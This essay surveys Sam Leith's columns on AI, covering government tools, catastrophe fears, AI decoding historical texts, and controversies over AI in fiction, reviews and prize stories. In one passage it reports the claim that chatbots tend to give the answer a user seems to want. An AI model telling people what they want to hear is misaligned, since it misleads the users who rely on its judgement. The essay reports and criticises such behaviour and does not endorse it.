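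Leith also objected on moral grounds. One of the models behind Humphrey was ChatGPT's, which he called "a plagiarism machine", and he quoted the copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that ministers could not regulate AI companies effectively while building them into the government. Others shared the concern about dependence. *Watch out, hallucinating Humphrey’s about in Whitehall* (2025), a page of readers' letters in the Guardian, responded to the paper's report on the same subject. One reader pointed out that a milk advertising campaign had used the name Humphrey in the 1970s.

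Near the end, Leith accepted that AI could save time by taking minutes and drafting memos, and said departments should adopt it cautiously, case by case. This concedes more than he seems to notice, because much of Humphrey does this kind of work. Its tools summarise documents, write up meetings and sort public responses to consultations, but do not decide who receives benefits. The government also struggled to keep up the "unseemly haste" he complained of. In July the political blog Guido Fawkes reported, in *Government goes slow on commitment to train 400000 civil servants in AI* (2025), that the training was due to start in seven weeks, but the Cabinet Office was still designing the course and did not know what it would cost.

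### Whether he became more frightened

In the slop column, Leith briefly listed the catastrophes people feared from AI, including mass unemployment, home-made plagues and an AI that turns everyone into paperclips. He saw no sign that any of them was about to happen, but thought the public should take them seriously because the experts did. He then turned to the cartoons, and ended by joking that becoming a paperclip might be a relief.

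On 14 September 2026 Leith published *The real reason AI is so frightening*. He began with Colonel Cathcart, the anxious commander in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, who lists recent events as "black eyes" or "feathers in my cap". The comparison suggests that Leith was responding to an accumulation of news rather than to one incident. He was writing at a time of general alarm. Three days later Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, imagined "any number of columnists" typing "Will AI kill us all?" into Google's AI search.

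Leith's tone had darkened since April 2025. That November he professed a "general horror at the march of AI", and by then fear was the title subject of a whole column, having earlier been limited to a paragraph and a joke. It is less clear that he had changed his estimate of the danger. He had taken the control problem seriously as early as February 2025, editors often write a columnist's headlines, and Cathcart's lists do not show which danger Leith found most frightening. The safest conclusion is that he gave the subject more weight, probably because of recent events, not that he had come to expect a catastrophe.

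Leith said in 2025 that he took the possibility of catastrophe seriously because experts did. This is sensible for a literary journalist, but it leaves his position open to challenge from people who dispute the experts' motives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Pitcher thinks companies revive it whenever AI drops out of the news, because frightening publicity attracts investment. Some of the best-known warnings do not fit that explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

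Leith is selective in his use of experts. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, hoped that AI might answer questions about humanity's purpose, and in *AI needs to be regulated* Leith called this hope "the purest and most ridiculous hooey". Hassabis is also among the experts who have warned of the danger, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He may be right about the danger and wrong about the hope, but Leith does not explain how a reader should tell.

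### What AI can do for historians

The "general horror" comes from the first sentence of *How AI is unlocking the mysteries of history* (16 November 2026), a column on a much more cheerful subject. Leith claims to "yield to nobody, as a rule" in his dislike of AI. In the terms of his book on rhetoric, this is an appeal to ethos, because praise is more convincing from a known sceptic. In its summary of the column, the magazine welcomes the prospect of bringing to light "high-level proofs buried in squiggles by the historic greats".

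The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) described how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 message from Napoleon's army that nobody had been able to read for more than 200 years. AI was also helping scholars to read some 10 million pages of Hebrew and the Herculaneum scrolls, which Vesuvius burned in AD 79. The "mixed feelings" were those of codebreakers who were sorry to see old puzzles solved so easily.

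Leith's pleasure in this kind of work was consistent with his earlier views. In February 2025 he had already praised AI's ability to find patterns in large amounts of data that people cannot see. Deciphering also suits the technology. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, explains that models do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the sources are in digital form and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. A decoded letter usually either makes sense or doesn't, while few arguments about why a war began can be settled that way.

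Other historians object to handing over the work at all. Hitchcock (2026) wrote in *History is a human craft* that AI poses the question "would you like me to do that for you?", and that in the classroom the answer should usually be no, because students are there to learn to interpret for themselves. Leith argues similarly about slop that people refine their ideas through the effort of making something. He could reply that decoding a manuscript only recovers what a person once wrote, and leaves the historian to decide what it means. But historians may not keep that role. A week after Leith's column, Humphries (2026) reported in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's newest model could research an open historical problem from beginning to end, including forming the hypotheses.

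## Columns on AI in literature: a novel, a polemic, a review and a prize story

Leith objects much more to AI that writes than to AI that deciphers manuscripts. By the spring of 2026 he was telling writers to avoid it altogether, though two years earlier he had defended a novelist who used ChatGPT in a prize-winning book.

### Rie Kudan's novel

In January 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, for a novel later published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. (Her English publisher spells her name Qudan.) One judge called the novel flawless. Kudan then announced that about 5 percent of the book quoted ChatGPT word for word.

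In *ChatGPT will kill off the Romantic genius* (UnHerd, 2024), Leith denied both that Kudan had cheated and that the judges had made fools of themselves. He argued that Kudan was using a chatbot's language to make a point about that kind of language, and that she decided which of its sentences to use and where. If the judges thought the novel was flawless, he wrote, then "by their own lights" it was. He added that Roland Barthes had announced the death of the author in 1967, and that schoolchildren now learn that a reader's interpretation of a poem matters more than what the poet meant.

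Leith wrote that the idea of a single inspired author who creates a wholly original text dates only from the Romantics and is "a two-century blip". Earlier writers often pretended to be copying even when they were making things up, because readers respected a story more if it had a source. Chaucer often cited "myn auctor", and Shakespeare reworked Holinshed's chronicles.

More recent writers have deliberately given up some control. In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara explained how to make a poem by cutting a newspaper article into single words, shaking them in a bag and copying them out in the order they emerged. William S. Burroughs and Brion Gysin took up this "cut-up" method in the 1960s. They also folded two pages together and read across the join. Georges Perec wrote a novel without the letter E. Leith suggested that even the sonnet could count as a sort of algorithm.

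Leith's argument ended with intertextuality, the theory that every text is made of other texts. On this view, readers understand a word through the other places they have met it, so anyone who writes is borrowing. Leith concluded that every author is "a meat-brained ChatGPT" trained on a lifetime's reading. He wondered whether people police the line between human and machine writing so fiercely because they suspect the difference is only one of degree.

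The comparison with Tzara is weaker than it looks. Tzara and Burroughs used chance to break up familiar phrases, whereas a language model tends to produce them because it favours probable continuations. Perec's rule made writing harder, while people mostly use language models to make it easier. The point about borrowing is also hard to reconcile with Leith's complaint that AI companies trained their models on books without permission. Prashant Kotak, a reader who commented below the essay, replied that Leith had trained himself on other people's copyright work too.

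Kudan's later account supports a simpler defence. She told Itakura (2025), in *Qudan Rie*, that she had used ChatGPT's text only for the answers a chatbot gives to her heroine, an architect, and that she had made up the 5 percent figure on the spot. In The Guardian's *Author Rie Qudan* (2025), she again called the figure an approximation. Quoting a chatbot as a chatbot is much like pasting a real newspaper report into a story. The novel's portrait of the chatbot is also unflattering, as Thorbecke (2025) shows in *This Novel Turned ChatGPT Panic Into Art* by quoting the heroine's complaint that the program is "so used to stealing the words of others" that it feels no shame. Leith's opening point about Kudan's purpose was therefore right, and he hardly needed to bring in the Dadaists to defend her.

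Kudan grew tired of questions about the percentage and later accepted a magazine's invitation to reverse it with a story that was 95 percent AI. Readers could see her prompts as well as the story. She said the AI "didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence".

### Matt Goodwin and "bookiness"

Matt Goodwin, a former academic and unsuccessful parliamentary candidate for the right-wing party Reform UK, published *Suicide of a Nation* in March 2026. The writer Andy Twelves found factual errors in it and quotations that seemed not to exist, and in The Spectator's *Did Matthew Goodwin use AI to write his book?* (2026) doubted that Goodwin had written it unaided. Some footnotes contained ChatGPT links.

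Goodwin replied that he had used AI only "to obtain datasets", which he called standard practice. When Leith wrote about the affair on 30 March, in The Spectator's *The illusion and delusion of Matt Goodwin* (2026), Goodwin had still not produced satisfactory sources for lines he attributed to Cicero, Livy, Friedrich Hayek and others. Merrick (2026), in *Matt Goodwin’s intellectual suicide*, remarked that all the false quotations shared Goodwin's own flat style. The Critic called it "plausible, if not proven" that an AI had invented them.

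Leith did not claim to know how much of the book came from AI, and he conceded that its spelling and grammar mistakes tended to support Goodwin's claim to have written it himself. He also included a fake quote from Margaret Thatcher warning that made-up quotes are a sign that someone has used ChatGPT for research.

Leith was more interested in why Goodwin had written a book at all, when most of his income came from social media, journalism and television. His answer was "bookiness", his word for the prestige that books and book-learning still have even as fewer people read books. He cited a Daily Telegraph survey in which today's elites were the group least likely to read books. He saw the doubtful footnotes as "clumsy tributes" to real scholarship, since footnotes suggest a library and quotations suggest that the author has read the people quoted.

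Leith argued that LLMs give students and authors the appearance of having read the books that the program alludes to on their behalf. The models could not exist without books, and nobody would want the appearance of learning if learning had no prestige. But if people ask AI first to read books for them and then to write them, they may forget why they valued books. In *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*, published in his newsletter a few days later, he more bluntly called the models "a parasite that threatens to kill the host organism".

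The decline in reading began long before ChatGPT, and Leith himself has blamed phones for much of it, so he overstates the case when he says LLMs are "killing off our interest in books". The Goodwin affair is also evidence against his claim. People were angry about the quotations because they still expect a book to be reliable. Some of the critics shared Goodwin's politics, including the commentator Tim Montgomerie, a Reform supporter who called for an inquiry.

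Leith is more convincing about trust. He asked who would believe that future authors had written their own books, even if they had. Readers who cannot tell real learning from imitation have less reason to pay for either, so honest authors suffer for the dishonesty of others.

### Alex Preston's review

On the afternoon the Goodwin column appeared, news broke that the New York Times had dropped the freelance critic Alex Preston. His review of a novel repeated parts of Christobel Kent's earlier review in the Guardian. Leith was astonished. Preston was a friendly acquaintance who had reviewed for him at The Spectator, and Leith considered him one of the few good fiction critics. The New York Times also pays well, whereas a British reviewer who gets £300 is "doing extremely well".

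Leith asked Preston what he had been thinking, and published the reply in the newsletter with Preston's permission. Preston said he had written a draft himself, but it was too short and he was in a hurry, so he asked an AI tool to expand and smooth it, and to put it into American spelling and the paper's house style. He looked at how the tool had tidied the ending but did not notice that it had also "dropped in language" from Kent's review. He called this "a complete failure of judgment" and said he had admitted it as soon as the paper asked.

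Leith believed Preston's explanation but did not think it excused him. He had briefly wondered whether a critic might blame AI to cover up ordinary plagiarism, but decided that nobody sane would copy the Guardian in the New York Times and expect to get away with it. In a note to the piece, he asked whether friendship and politics had made him too kind to Preston and too hard on Goodwin. He saw a difference in their reactions, since Preston was mortified and Goodwin was defiant.

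The affair gave Leith one reason for optimism. Most critics file reviews a few weeks before a book comes out, when there are few other reviews for a chatbot to draw on. He suspected that Kent's sentences had survived almost unchanged because the tool had little else to mix them with.

This holds only for a chatbot that has not been given the book. Publishers often send critics digital proofs, and a critic can upload one to a program that will summarise the plot, pick out quotations and offer a judgement without drawing on anyone else's review. Critics can therefore probably cheat more safely before publication than Leith supposes. Preston's case is a poor test of this, because he wrote after the Guardian had published. If he had given the tool the novel, it might well have padded his draft without borrowing from Kent, and the New York Times might never have found out.

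Leith's better argument, which he mentions only in passing, is about "the human experience of reading a book". A review tells readers what one person made of a book after reading it, so an AI-written review under a critic's name misleads them, even if every sentence is original and fair. Leith advised writers not to touch these tools "with a disinfected plastic wand".

### Jamir Nazir's story

In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The entrepreneur Nabeel Qureshi said on X that ChatGPT had written it, and pointed to its many "not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, added that the AI detector Pangram, which estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, had scored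 it as 100 percent AI-generated.

In *AI paranoia has come for fiction*, published on 20 May, Leith thought the story "not much good" whoever had written it, and quoted the sentence "Her hair is midnight rain; her laugh is bright as zinc". But he said that people had been writing this sort of thing for years, and that a couple of strangers' hunches did not prove AI had written the story. He thought that without a confession the public would probably never know.

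Leith mainly criticized the judges. One of them had praised prose that "pulses with a voice of restraint and quiet authority", a phrase Leith thought meant very little. He wrote that plenty of people make careers in literature without being able to tell good writing from bad. They have learned to recognize and applaud what passes for literary prose, with its solemn similes and showy adjectives, and AI can produce unlimited amounts of it.

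Leith did not think anyone could reliably detect AI writing. He wrote that AI detectors produce false positives "left, right and centre" and cannot explain their findings any better than a Magic Eight Ball. He did not trust human readers to spot it either, because the supposed signs of AI prose, such as antithesis and groups of three, have been part of rhetoric since Cicero, and Lincoln used both at Gettysburg. He dismissed publishers' schemes for certifying human work as a "Scout's honour" with a sticker on the cover. The Commonwealth Foundation, which organises the prize, had said that it must rely on trust. Leith called this "wet" but probably the only possible conclusion.

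Granta's publisher was equally uncertain. Rausing (2026) said in a statement that the magazine had no part in choosing the winners and had shown the story to the chatbot Claude. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few oddly specific passages suggested a human core. Rausing left the stories online until the Foundation reached a conclusion.

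The journalist Ian Leslie found both Leith and Rausing "bewilderingly passive". In *Why Writers Should Use AI More*, Leslie (2026) argued that literary people fail to recognise AI prose because they read so little of it. He thought a general chatbot was the wrong tool for detecting it, since chatbots tend to give the answer the user seems to want. Pangram's developers instead collect millions of passages by human writers, generate an AI version of each, and train the detector to tell them apart. Leslie treated Pangram's result as confirming what a reader could already see, and said the organisers owed it to everyone who had entered their own work to interview Nazir and look for the other books he claimed to have written.

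Leslie has the stronger argument about detectors. Pangram tested all the winning stories since 2012 and classed them all as human except one from 2025 and three from 2026. Scroll.in gave the scores of the other two from 2026, by the winners from Malta and India, as 100 and 88 percent. A program that flagged stories at random would surely have flagged some written before ChatGPT existed. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are biased against "non-standard" English, but the Stanford research cited for this dates from 2023 and did not test Pangram. Pangram also classed stories by earlier winners from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean as human. Still, the company was testing its own product on a small number of stories, and a good overall record does not prove who wrote a particular one.

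Nazir insisted the story was his own work, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). The Foundation then did roughly what Leslie had asked for and reached the opposite conclusion. Farook announced on 22 June, in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), that staff had interviewed all the regional winners and examined notes, working drafts and time-stamped files, and were satisfied that none had used AI to write their stories. The Foundation did not use a detector, partly because it did not want to feed unpublished work into AI tools without the writers' consent.

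On 30 June Nazir won the overall prize, from more than 7,800 entries. Granta had already ended its partnership with the prize. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, Nazir said in a film made for the announcement that the story came from memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad and that he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone. Leith had joked in May that Nazir did not exist if the rumours about an AI-generated author photograph were true, which was careless in a column that complained about other people's hunches.

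Drafts and interviews are much better evidence than a promise, though a dated draft does not show where each sentence came from. Other prizes now face the same problem. In October The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza, except a quotation from someone else's poem. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reported that the prize upheld the award in November after interviewing Kundizeza and analysing the metadata of his drafts. It will now require shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI, which is close to the Scout's honour promise that Leith had mocked.

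### Borrowing and trust

Leith's defence of Kudan and his later hostility are easier to reconcile case by case than as general principles. Kudan publicly disclosed her use of AI, although only after she had won, and the chatbot's sentences served a purpose in her novel. Preston's readers did not know that he had used AI, and it added nothing to his review except length. Goodwin's disputed quotations raise a different problem, because non-fiction has to be accurate whatever its author's intentions. If the Foundation is right, Nazir's case is unlike the others because he had nothing to disclose.

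Leith judged Nazir's story by the words on the page, much as he had said in 2024 that people should judge Kudan's novel. He thought the prose was bad and would have been equally bad if a person had written it. But his opinion of prize judges changed. In 2024 he took their admiration as good evidence that a novel worked, provided they were "decent critics". In 2026 he wrote that hardly any critics of fiction are good, which makes his earlier defence of the Akutagawa judges seem rather generous.

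Leith wrote almost nothing about trust in the 2024 essay, but by 2026 it was his main concern. If only the finished text matters, readers have no reason to care whether Nazir or ChatGPT wrote his story. Leith now thinks they do care, and that AI is eating away at their confidence like a flesh-eating disease. He could reconcile the two views by saying that a novelist may use AI openly and for a reason. But he makes no such exception in his advice to writers, and nobody who followed that advice could have written *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*.

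Leith did not become stricter about borrowing in general. In January 2026 the scholar Alessandro Gallenzi revealed that the young Dylan Thomas had published at least a dozen poems by other people under his own name, mostly in his school magazine. Leith was amused, and in *Who cares if Dylan Thomas was a plagiarist?* (The Spectator, 2026) he quoted T. S. Eliot's remark that "immature poets imitate; mature poets steal" and argued that great poets know exactly what to steal. The schoolboy already had the ear to pick out good light verse, and he grew up to be an unusually original poet.

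Leith returned to Eliot's line in November, at the start of *Was Jilly Cooper a plagiarist?* (Leith, 2026). The Irish Times reported an allegation that Cooper's novel *Prudence* (1978) contains several passages from Cyra McFadden's *The Serial* (*Rivals author Jilly Cooper accused of plagiarising works of two other novelists*, 2026). Two days later, on his podcast, Leith discussed when borrowing becomes theft with Kate Maltby, who had investigated the case for The Observer, and the novelist Philip Hensher, who defended Cooper.

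The Thomas column suggests that Leith forgives borrowing when the borrower has chosen the words, and chosen them well. He never states this principle, but it fits most of his verdicts. Thomas picked the poems he stole, and Kudan decided which of ChatGPT's sentences to keep. Preston did not choose Kent's sentences and, by his own account, did not know they were there.
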